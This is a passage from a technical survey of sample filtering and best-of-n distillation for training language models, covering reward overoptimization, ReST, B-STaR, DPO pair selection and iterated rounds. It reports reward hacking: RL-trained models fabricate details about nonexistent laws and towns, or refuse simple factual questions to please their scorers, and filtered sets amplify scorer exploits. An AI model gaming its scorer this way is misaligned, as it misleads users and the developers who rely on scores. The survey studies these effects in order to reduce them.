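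Reinforcement learning against similar scorers left a larger gap. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in score had no matching rise in gold score, although the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling. The models had learned what each scorer rewarded. Those trained against the Qwen scorer invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in at least 97% of tests. Those trained against the Llama scorer did not answer 67% to 98% of simple factual questions, and usually explained how to look the answer up instead.

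In one pairing of model and scorer, extra formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned score after reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-n. A single round of filtering doesn't change how the reference model writes, so it may exploit fewer of a scorer's weaknesses than training against the scorer does.

Yano and colleagues explain why a peak need not appear. For problems with right and wrong answers, going from one answer to two improves accuracy if right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. At very large n, the outcome depends only on whether right or wrong answers produce the highest scores. Yano and colleagues therefore distinguish four patterns, in which accuracy rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls steadily. The 2022 formula can take all four shapes if α and β may be negative, and it has a peak only if both are positive.

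Researchers have studied judge models less. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train models to write stories. The gold scorer was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The models kept generating new pairs of stories and learning from the judge's choices, a method called online direct preference optimization (DPO), so the study did not filter a fixed set of answers.

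Larger judges generally produced better models, even when the judge was already larger than the model it was training. In some runs, the model's gold rating clearly rose and then fell. One 4-billion-parameter model reached 803 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, and dropped to 501 by the end of the run.

They found that, with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked after about 130 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model after about 320, and smaller ones near the end of training, at around step 460. This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that model size has almost no effect on the location of the peak. However, they measured that location by KL divergence, and a larger model may move further from its starting point with each step.

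On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold scorer more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak. A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to how well it holds up under optimization. However, the two kinds of judge had been trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

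### Gold scorers and people

All these peaks were measured with a gold scorer that people might disagree with. Gao and colleagues point out that their results might not carry over to real settings if reward models make similar mistakes. Their gold scorer and their trained scorers were all GPT-3-series models. If the gold and trained scorers overrate the same answers, the gold score will keep rising where human ratings would fall, and the true peak will come earlier than the measured one.

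The story-writing study illustrates the uncertainty. Its gold scorer matched the Reddit votes on 79% of the human-written pairs reserved for testing, but nobody compared its ratings of the trained models' stories with human readers' ratings. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the stories in 80 matched pairs, it chose the direct judges' side in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the gold scorer's ranking.

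Choi and colleagues instead used human ratings from existing datasets, in which several people had rated each machine-written summary, translation or story. Most of their tests used one person's ratings as the score and the average of the other people's ratings as true quality. Another test used scores from GPT-4o. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how much quality would improve on the rest as they gave high-scoring items more weight. At a pressure of 0.1 nats, the average prediction error was 4% to 17% of the average gain.

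This supports the initial shape of the law with real human judgements, but 0.1 nats is very light selection, since even best-of-2 applies 0.19 nats if there are no ties. Of the 2,101 best-of-n settings that Choi and colleagues examined, only four fell within the range they had checked. They warn that a negative B means only that gains are starting to slow and does not predict a later decline. No experiment described here has tracked human ratings of best-of-n answers through a peak and into a decline.

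The best-of-n results in both scaling-law papers also cover only the selected answers. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on those answers, and a trained model may capture only part of the gain. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 968 pairs, each containing the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers. They then used the trained model's probabilities to reweight a fixed set of answers and scored the result with a separate reward model. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL divergence.

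## What fine-tuning learns from a strictly filtered set

A model fine-tuned on the kept samples answers users without a filter, so whatever it learned from those samples directly affects its answers. A stricter filter changes how many of the scorer's mistakes end up in the training set. It also leaves fewer samples, often covering fewer prompts.

### Imitating the kept samples

Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability that the model gives to the kept samples. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that for best-of-n this is the same as minimising a KL divergence, and the argument works for any filter:

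KL(kept ‖ model) = average over kept samples of (log P_kept − log P_model).

Here P_kept is a sample's probability after filtering and P_model is its probability under the model in training. Training cannot change P_kept, so it reduces the divergence only by raising P_model. The formula includes neither the score nor true quality, so a model that learned perfectly would produce the answers the filter keeps, in the same proportions, including those the scorer overrated.

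In the earlier example with one exploit in a hundred answers, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean produced a set in which 31% of answers were exploits. A perfect imitator trained on that set would write exploits 31% of the time, up from 1%. The threshold that gave the highest mean quality kept about 10% of answers, and an imitator trained on those would still write exploits about a tenth of the time. If an exploit can do serious harm, as dangerous medical advice can, developers may prefer a laxer filter than the one that maximises mean quality. Keeping half of the answers, for instance, would limit exploits to 2%.

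The model also learns from milder scoring errors. Suppose length and score have a correlation of 0.3, but length has no effect on true quality. If length and score are both normally distributed, the winners of best-of-10 are on average 0.3 × 1.539 = 0.46 standard deviations longer than the reference model's answers, and the winners of best-of-100 are 0.75 standard deviations longer. No single answer looks like an exploit, but the model learns to write longer answers.

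Habits like these may be easier to learn than what makes the kept answers good. A confident tone or a preference for bullet points can recur in answers to thousands of prompts and carries over to new ones, whereas the fact that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure helps only with questions about ibuprofen. A fine-tuned model could therefore learn more of the scorer's errors than of the quality the filter selected for, although the experiments below did not measure the two separately.

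### How close a trained model comes to live best-of-n

Developers can also use best-of-n without training. The model writes n answers to each user's question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the "Pro" tiers of chatbots often use related techniques. Writing n answers makes every reply about n times as expensive, so developers have a strong reason to train the model to write the highest-scoring answers directly. Researchers call this distilling best-of-n.

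*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that one round of distillation can at best match live best-of-n from the starting model. Plain fine-tuning tends to fall short, partly because of the direction of the divergence it minimises. Suppose a model has learned the kept distribution perfectly, except that a tenth of the time it still writes an answer the threshold would reject. The divergence in the formula above is then only log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, so training has little left to correct. Swapping the two distributions gives the backward KL divergence, which is infinite here because rejected answers have zero probability in the kept set. Minimising it puts much more pressure on the model to stop writing such answers.

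Sessa and colleagues compared the two directions of divergence by training a model to match best-of-8 sampling at summarising news articles. Plain fine-tuning on the winners raised the model's score ranks less than minimising the backward divergence did. An equal mixture of the two raised the ranks about as much as minimising the backward divergence alone, and kept both divergences low.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared trained models with live best-of-n. In the first test, a small GPT-2 model wrote film reviews, and each review's score was a classifier's estimate of how likely it was to be positive. Plain fine-tuning on the best-of-n winners did not achieve both high scores and a low KL divergence. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to minimise the backward KL divergence, came closest to live best-of-n but did not match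 it.

In their second test, models summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model not used in training scored the summaries. Live best-of-100 again scored highest at every sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). For one post, the reference model's summary scored 3.08, the trained model's 6.79 and the live best-of-100 summary 9.18. But both reward models came from the Pythia family, so the larger one may have shared some of the smaller one's errors.

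*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports a more favourable result. Its method trains on both the best and the worst of n answers. With n = 8, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained model closely matched live best-of-8. It won most comparisons with the reference model while barely changing the average length of its answers. Other training methods had to change length more to win as often. When Amini and colleagues tried the same method on summaries, it did well at low temperatures, but at high ones its average scores fell to about the reference model's level or below.

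Whether these gaps change the best n depends on their form. Suppose the trained model writes like the winners in 60% of its answers and as it did before in the rest. Its gain in quality is then 60% of the winners' gain at every n, so the best n is the same for training as for live selection. If training instead moves every answer part of the way toward the winners, as a laxer filter would, the best n is higher for training than for live selection. None of these experiments shows which description is more accurate.

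Sessa and colleagues expect distilling best-of-n to cause overoptimization too if n is large enough. They also conjecture that distillation is more robust to a scorer's errors than ordinary reinforcement learning, because best-of-n depends only on how the scorer ranks answers and mainly discourages bad ones. These properties would not help if the scorer ranked bad answers first.

### What each kept sample costs

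If a fraction a of samples passes the filter, each kept sample takes 1/a generations on average. Best-of-n takes n generations per kept sample, and top-k of n takes n/k.

| Acceptance rate | Generations per kept sample | Kept from 100,000 generations | Generations needed to keep 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
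| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 million |

Generating even a hundred samples for each one kept may be practical for short chat answers, but it is less so for agents that carry out long tasks. The training examples in *daVinci-Agency* (2026) are records of an AI agent working through a series of linked programming jobs, and they average 85,000 tokens. If one attempt in ten passed and the failures were equally long, each kept record would require generating 850,000 tokens.

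Developers who cannot pay for more generations have to accept a smaller training set, and a pool-wide threshold removes a larger share of hard prompts than easy ones. In an earlier example, one threshold kept 18% of the answers to easy prompts and 2% of the answers to hard ones. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts of each kind and the model answers each prompt ten times. An easy prompt has an 86% chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of keeping at least one answer and a hard prompt has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so the training set covers about 860 easy prompts and 180 hard ones. The developers would have to generate 114 answers to a hard prompt to give it a 90% chance of staying in.

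Selecting answers separately for each prompt keeps prompts that a strict filter would drop because none of their answers pass. Capping the number of answers per prompt, as ReST-EM does, cannot restore those prompts.

### Losing variety

A large training set can still contain little variety if the filter keeps many versions of the same answer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked this on math problems in *B-STAR*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on solutions from the MATH training set, then trained it on its own solutions over nine rounds. In one version, the filter kept every solution with the correct final answer. Another version also used step-by-step scores from a process reward model.

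| Model | Solved on a single attempt | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the MATH solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Own solutions, answer check only | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Own solutions, answer check and process reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% |

With the answer check alone, the model solved more problems in a single attempt but fewer within 32 attempts. The proportion of different equations among its correct solutions also fell sharply. This matters for later filtering because a filter cannot keep a correct solution that the model never writes. Adding the process reward model largely prevented the decline. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer favours similar lines of reasoning, while step-by-step scores preserve several good ones.

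Developers can also make the filter remove repeats. Anil and colleagues did this for a model that generates molecules, where a sample passes only if it is stable. If the model produces the same stable molecule five times, the filter keeps one copy at random. This rule lowers the acceptance rate but makes the training set more varied, so a stricter filter does not have to reduce variety. Applying the rule to text would require a way to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

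### B-STaR: balancing quantity against correctness

B-STaR, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, adjusts the strictness of the filter during training. Before each round, it tries out different settings and picks the ones with the highest average balance score. For a single problem,

balance score = min(n′/n\*, 1) × n′/n,

where n is the number of solutions the filter keeps, n′ is the number of different correct solutions among them, and n\* is a target for n′. The first factor penalises having too few correct solutions. It stops rising once the target is met, so easy problems gain nothing by supplying dozens more. The second factor is the proportion of kept solutions that are correct and distinct.

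Suppose the model writes 64 solutions to a problem, of which 16 are correct and all different, and the target is 8.

| Solutions kept | Correct ones among them | First factor | Second factor | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Keeping everything and keeping only two perfect solutions are equally bad by this measure. The filter in the last row lets in two wrong solutions but scores far higher than either. A lower target would favour stricter filters. With a target of 2, for example, keeping only the two perfect solutions would get the maximum score of 1.

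Zeng and colleagues set the target by dividing the number of examples they wanted per round by the number of problems and rounding up. For mathematics, they wanted 67,500 examples from 11,500 problems, so the target was 6. Before each round, they calculated the average balance score on 600 problems for each combination of temperature, from 0.5 to 1.2, and threshold, from −1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1. They then used the best combination on all the problems.

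| Round | Threshold | Temperature | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.470 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.538 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.589 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.621 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.646 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.660 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.673 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.678 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.679 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the filter should be strict while the model is weak and loosen as it improves, whereas ReST raises its threshold. But their threshold moved only once, by one step on a 21-value scale. When they repeated the search in steps of 0.01, the threshold drifted down from −0.02 in the first round to −0.15 in the eighth and then rose to −0.06 in the last, while the temperature changed much more.

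The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the score. The score is described as a process score between −1 and 1, plus 1 for a correct answer, so no correct solution can score below 0. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 should let in more wrong solutions and practically no correct ones, which would reduce the balance score. The experiment therefore probably used a different scale than the paper describes, and the values −0.1 and 0 mean little outside that scale.

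The researchers tested the two adjustments separately. GSM8K is a set of easier, school-level problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (temperature 1.0, threshold 0) | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Fixed at B-STaR's final values (1.1 and −0.1) | 40.4 | 18.2 |

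When only the threshold was adjusted, the model solved seven more of the 500 MATH test problems, a gain of 1.4 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. When both the threshold and the temperature were adjusted, it solved 23 more than the fixed version. On GSM8K, most of the improvement came from adjusting the temperature.

The last row shows that using B-STaR's final settings from the start was harmful. The high temperature in the early rounds is a more likely cause than the threshold, because B-STaR used the same threshold in eight of its nine rounds. Zeng and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of fixed settings, and the best of them still did worse than B-STaR. With a stronger starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was small. B-STaR solved 29.2% of the MATH problems, compared with 28.2% for the best alternative.

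The experiment supports adjusting how the model generates samples more than it supports adjusting the filter. The balance score is still useful for comparing filters, but only where someone can count the correct solutions, as with MATH, which comes with known answers. For self-revisions that should be honest or harmless, developers would need people to grade a sample of what each filter keeps. If they used the filter's own scorer to count good answers, the count would miss the scorer's errors.

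### Comparing training sets of equal size

When a stricter threshold produces a worse model, the cause may be worse examples or just fewer of them. Developers can find out which by training a third model on a random subset of the looser set, the same size as the stricter set. The invented test scores below show two possible outcomes.

| Training set | Examples | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
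| Top 50% of samples | 50,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Random tenth of the top 50% | 5,000 | 55 | 61 |
| Top 5% of samples | 5,000 | 59 | 56 |

The first and last rows alone show the strict filter doing worse in both outcomes. In outcome A, it does four points better than the laxer filter at equal size, so it chooses better examples and the developers should generate more of them. In outcome B, the random tenth does almost as well as the full set, so the amount of data hardly matters. The strict set is the same size as the random tenth but does five points worse, which suggests that the filter is selecting for the scorer's errors.

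The two sets should also cover the same prompts as far as possible. If the top 5% comes mostly from easy prompts or contains many repeated answers, a model trained on it could do worse than one trained on a looser set of the same size, even if the scorer is perfect. Developers should train both models for the same number of steps, so that training length doesn't affect the comparison.

*daVinci-Agency* tests whether to filter at all, using training sets of equal size. The researchers took linked changes from the histories of nine open-source software projects and had GLM-4.6, an open model, attempt them in sequence. GLM-4.6 also judged each attempt, comparing it with the code the project's developers had written and scoring it from 0 to 1. An attempt that scored below 0.8 could be revised up to three times using the judge's comments, and the filter discarded it if it still fell short. The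 researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on either 1,181 filtered examples or 1,181 unfiltered ones.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
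| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Both sets had the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap between 0.421 and 0.205. Filtering helped mostly by preventing damage. The filtered model's average was only 0.016 above the original model's. All of that gain came from SciCode, and on the other four tests together the filtered model did slightly worse.

If only the filtered set included attempts that GLM-4.6 had revised, some of the gap may be due to revision rather than selection. The test gives a strong reason to remove failed attempts from this kind of data. But it compared only one threshold with unfiltered data, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 would have worked better.

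The paper's headline comparison is less informative about filtering. Fine-tuning on 239 daVinci-Agency examples gave an average score of 0.475 on six tests, while fine-tuning on 66,000 examples from another dataset, SWE-Smith, gave 0.373. The datasets differ in size, selection, tasks and the models that produced them, and any of these differences could explain the result.

### When the rejected answer causes the decline

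Some training methods use rejected answers as well as chosen ones. DPO, for example, trains on pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A common recipe is to generate n answers to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this recipe with n increasing from 5 to 200. Each prompt gives one pair whatever n is, so the number of examples stayed the same.

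They trained four models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions for which a language model judges the answers. As the number of samples increased, one model's results fluctuated, two mostly declined, and the fourth improved slightly before declining. On its own, this pattern looks like overoptimization, in which stricter selection favors answers that the scorer overrated.

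To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. They generated 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers form 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always the chosen one. They trained each of the four models separately on each kind of pair, which produced 84 fine-tuned models.

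The best results came from rejecting an answer that scored about two standard deviations below the mean instead of the lowest-scoring one. With that rejected answer, performance improved as the chosen answer's score rose. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.18%, after a correction for length. The usual pairing of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers gave about three points less. Pairs whose scores were too close together did much worse. The win rate was 34.63% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean and the chosen answer was two above.

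Xiao and colleagues then kept the rejected answer fixed as the worst of five samples and varied only the chosen answer, taking the best of n. Performance rose with n, at least up to a point, so the decline under the usual recipe came mainly from the rejected answers. If scores are normally distributed, the worst answer is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean when n is 5, and 2.75 below it when n is 200. An answer that bad may be so obviously wrong that the model learns little from rejecting it. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pair the researchers plotted, but not the best model. They take this as a possible sign of overfitting.

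The worst of five answers usually scores closer to the mean than two standard deviations below it, the position that worked best in the first experiment, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme. The relevant finding for a filter that discards rejected answers is that choosing the best of up to 200 answers (about 4.3 nats of selection pressure at 200) did no clear harm. However, the AlpacaEval 2 judge may favor some of the same traits as the scorer, in which case its ratings might not show a decline that people would notice.

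### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

Reward weighting, an alternative to a threshold, keeps all the samples and gives higher-scoring ones more influence on training. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on BAGEL, a model that writes out its reasoning and then generates an image.

BAGEL produced 357,300 samples for about 3,500 prompts of kinds it often got wrong, such as requests for a certain number of objects or for written text in the image. A second model scored each image by estimating the probability that it matched the prompt. The threshold filter kept the 204,181 samples (57.1%) that scored at least 0.5. The weighted version gave each sample a weight of exp(5z), where z is its score in standard deviations from the mean.

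| Training | Objects and positions (GenEval) | World knowledge (WISE) | Text in images | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Weighted, for reasoning only | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Weighted, for reasoning and images | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

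Full weighting beat the threshold on every measure in the paper. The filtered model was hardly better than one trained on all the samples, and no better than the original BAGEL on the first three measures in the table. One reason may be that the filter let through too many bad images. On a separate set of images that an object detector had labelled, more than half of the incorrect ones scored at least 0.5.

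Chen and colleagues conclude that how training uses the score matters more than filtering by it. But their weights also favoured the highest scores much more strongly than the threshold did. An average-scoring sample had a weight of 1 and the top-scoring samples had a weight of 262, while the threshold treated scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. A stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap, but they report only this one.

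Two differences in training could also have affected the fully weighted model's advantage over the filtered version. Its image weights averaged 73.9 and were not rescaled, so images influenced training more than in the filtered version, although a limit on the size of each update reduced this effect. The filtered version also had a warm-up period twice as long. Neither difference applied to the version that weighted only the reasoning, and its advantage over the filtered version was much smaller. It scored 0.79 against 0.78 for objects and positions, and 0.057 against 0.009 for text in images.

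Filtering seems to have caused little of the loss of diversity here. Training on all the samples with equal weight lowered the diversity score from 0.209 to 0.143, and adding the threshold lowered it only slightly further, to 0.134. The 0.209 score for the original BAGEL comes from earlier work, so different image settings may account for part of the first drop.

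## Filtering over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure by fine-tuning a model on its filtered answers, having the new model write another batch, and filtering that too. Each filter may be mild, but together they can be very strict. The outcome depends largely on whether the developers keep the same scorer or retrain it between rounds.

### How mild filters compound

Suppose a filter keeps the top 10% of a model's answers, and fine-tuning reproduces the kept set perfectly. The new model then writes only answers from the old model's top 10%. If the developers use the same scorer to keep the top 10% of the new batch, they are left with the top 1% of the original answers. Acceptance rates multiply, so selection pressures add:

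log(1/a₁) + log(1/a₂) = log(1/(a₁a₂)).

Two rounds at 2.30 nats therefore apply 4.61 nats, the same as one filter that keeps 1%. Best-of-n also compounds, because picking the best of ten answers that were each the best of ten gives the best of a hundred. The total pressure is then 3.62 nats, somewhat more than twice the 1.40 nats of a single best-of-10.

Repeated rounds make very strict filtering possible with far fewer generations. To get 10,000 answers from the original top 1%, developers need a million generations in one round, but only 200,000 in two rounds that each keep the top 10%. Six rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-1,000,000, which hardly anyone has the compute to run in a single round.

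The scorer's errors also compound. In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred exploits the scorer and passes any cut-off. The table shows the effect of keeping the higher-scoring half of the current model's answers in each round.

| Round | Share of original answers still in use | Exploits | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8% | 0.93 |
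| 4 | 6.3% | 16% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64% | −0.55 |

The filter is equally lax in every round, but the share of exploits doubles each time, and quality falls after the third round. With a filter that keeps only the top 10%, the first round would be close to the optimum, but the second would be disastrous because exploits would make up a tenth of the answers from the model trained in the first round, enough to fill the top tenth of the next batch.

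Real training compounds less than this, because a fine-tuned model captures only part of what the filter selected. But restarting each round of fine-tuning from the original model does not prevent compounding. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) notes that STaR and ReST-EM both restart this way, and that information still passes from round to round through the selected data.

With a fixed cut-off or a pass/fail check, once a model reproduces the kept set perfectly, all its answers pass and another round changes nothing. Later rounds can help only with what earlier training failed to teach, so their gains should shrink. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports such a decline in four independent training runs with automatically checked answers. The second round's average gain was about a quarter of the first's on easy tasks (1.9 against 7.2) and just over half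 on hard ones (2.8 against 5.1).

### ReST: tightening within a batch

ReST, the method that Gulcehre and colleagues tested on machine translation, has an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, called the Grow step, the current model writes a large batch of translations. It wrote 100 for each German sentence in IWSLT 2014, a set of German sentences with English translations. The researchers added the model's translations to the original human ones and scored everything with a reward model called Metric X.

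In the inner loop, called the Improve step, the researchers kept the translations that scored above a threshold and fine-tuned the model on them. They then raised the threshold and fine-tuned again on the translations from the same batch that still passed. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the full sequence of thresholds was 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and shorter runs skipped the lowest ones. Because models quickly overfit small datasets, each step continued from the previous model at a lower learning rate.

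The table gives average scores on IWSLT, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Training on the model's own translations without a filter added one point, and the Improve steps added another 5.9. The second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on a set of web translations.

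A second Grow step compounds the filtering because the model trained on the filtered translations writes the new batch. Raising the threshold within a batch does not compound it, since every translation that scores above 0.99 also scores above 0.9. A model that fitted the final subset perfectly would end up the same if the researchers had used only the last threshold. The intermediate steps matter because real models do not fit the data perfectly.

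Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They rated every version of ReST above the model trained only on human translations, but their ranking of the versions differed from Metric X's. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one Grow step gave the best human scores, even though the reward kept rising with more steps. They suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained on.

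They also found faults in the scores that could lead strict selection to favor bad translations. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score. Scores also varied much more among translations that people had rated 3 or lower than among better ones. In Yano and colleagues' model, a wider spread of scores among bad answers makes best-of-n backfire.

### Why B-STaR could loosen its filter

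ReST raises its filtering threshold while reusing one fixed batch of outputs. B-STaR slightly lowered its threshold over nine rounds, changing it between batches generated by different models. The two schedules need not conflict, because ReST also starts a new sequence of thresholds with each new batch, setting the first above that batch's average score.

A fixed threshold filters less strictly as the model improves. A threshold of 0.8 may reject most of a batch when the average answer scores 0.71, but accept most of it once training has raised the average to 0.83. Developers who want to keep the same fraction of answers each round therefore have to raise the threshold. But the effects of filtering accumulate over rounds, so filtering less strictly later can make sense even if a strict filter was right for the first batch.

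The methods also have different aims. Gulcehre and colleagues chose thresholds to raise the average reward, while B-STaR's balance score is higher when there are enough different correct solutions. Neither experiment shows that its schedule is best for true quality.

### What retraining the scorer could gain

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of the latest model's answers between Grow steps and using them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such updates for reinforcement learning. Their single-round law is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the scorer before each one. Every round then gains

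(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

and the k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds βd log k. The benefit grows slowly, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

The same reasoning extends to best-of-n, although Gao and colleagues did not carry it out. Their single-round law for best-of-n is d(α − βd), so a round that covers d/k gains (d/k)(α − βd/k). Over k rounds, the total is

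R = d(α − βd/k).

Retraining over k rounds leaves the benefit αd unchanged and divides the loss βd² by k. With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the net gain at d = 2 is 1 with one round, 1.5 with two and 1.75 with four. The peak also moves out to d = kα/(2β), where the gain is kα²/(4β). Two rounds could therefore gain twice as much as one if d is set to the peak in each case.

The formula is probably too optimistic, partly because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. For this to hold, the retrained scorer must be as good at judging the new model's answers as the old scorer was at judging the old model's, and the answers must still vary as much in quality. But filtering reduces variation, so even with a perfect scorer, the second round would improve the answers less. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 10% raises the mean by 1.755 standard deviations,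 and keeping the top 10% of those raises it by only another 0.91.

Another assumption is that distances add up across rounds, so that two rounds at d = 1 cover d = 2. This is correct when each round shifts a bell curve in the same direction without changing its shape, because doubling the shift quadruples the KL divergence and so doubles its square root, d. Repeated filtering covers less distance than this. With a fixed scorer and a perfect fit, two rounds of best-of-6, each about 1 nat, are equivalent to one round of best-of-36, which is 2.6 nats from the original model, or d = 1.6. Gao and colleagues also expect their own formula to fail when k is large, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the single-round law probably breaks down.

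Without retraining, splitting the filtering into several rounds would not help. If the model fits the filtered data perfectly, several rounds with a fixed scorer are equivalent to one stricter round, with all the same scorer errors.

### Four rounds with retrained reward models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. Their main language model had 410 million parameters, and their gold scorer was a reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold scorer compared pairs of the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model against it.

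In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the score and the gold score had narrowed. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version tested.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data. But the fourth round was still much better than the first when the researchers kept the amount of data constant, so fresh comparisons also helped.

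The most reliable version restarted from the original language model every round. It kept what the researchers had learned about scoring but discarded the previous round's training. Continuing from the latest model, which is closer to what the formula by Gao and colleagues assumes, worked much worse. That version overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. A better scorer may therefore not repair a model that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Wolf and colleagues did not test filters, which change a model less abruptly, so the damage might be easier to undo with filtering.

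### Where a fixed verifier leads

If developers never update the scorer, its errors eventually determine the result. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list of features x. The true relationship has coefficients θ\*, and the verifier judges answers by its own coefficients, θc. It accepts an answer if

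|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

where r is the acceptance radius, ‖x‖ is the length of the feature list as a vector, and σc allows for noise. A smaller r means a stricter filter. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ\*.

One round of filtering trades variance for bias. Consider the model's squared error in one direction of the feature space, in units of the noise variance. Before filtering it is 1/μ², where μ is larger the more real data the model has learned from. After one round it is roughly

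b² + m²/μ² + m/n,

leaving out a cross term that vanishes if the verifier is unbiased. Here n is the number of accepted samples for that direction. The factor m is below 1 and reflects how much the filter reduces random error, while b is the error that comes from the verifier's bias. Filtering helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the other two terms. It therefore helps most when the model started with little real data, the verifier is nearly unbiased and many samples pass.

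Over many rounds, the starting data matter less and less. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model's coefficients converge to θc. The radius affects how fast they converge but not the limit.

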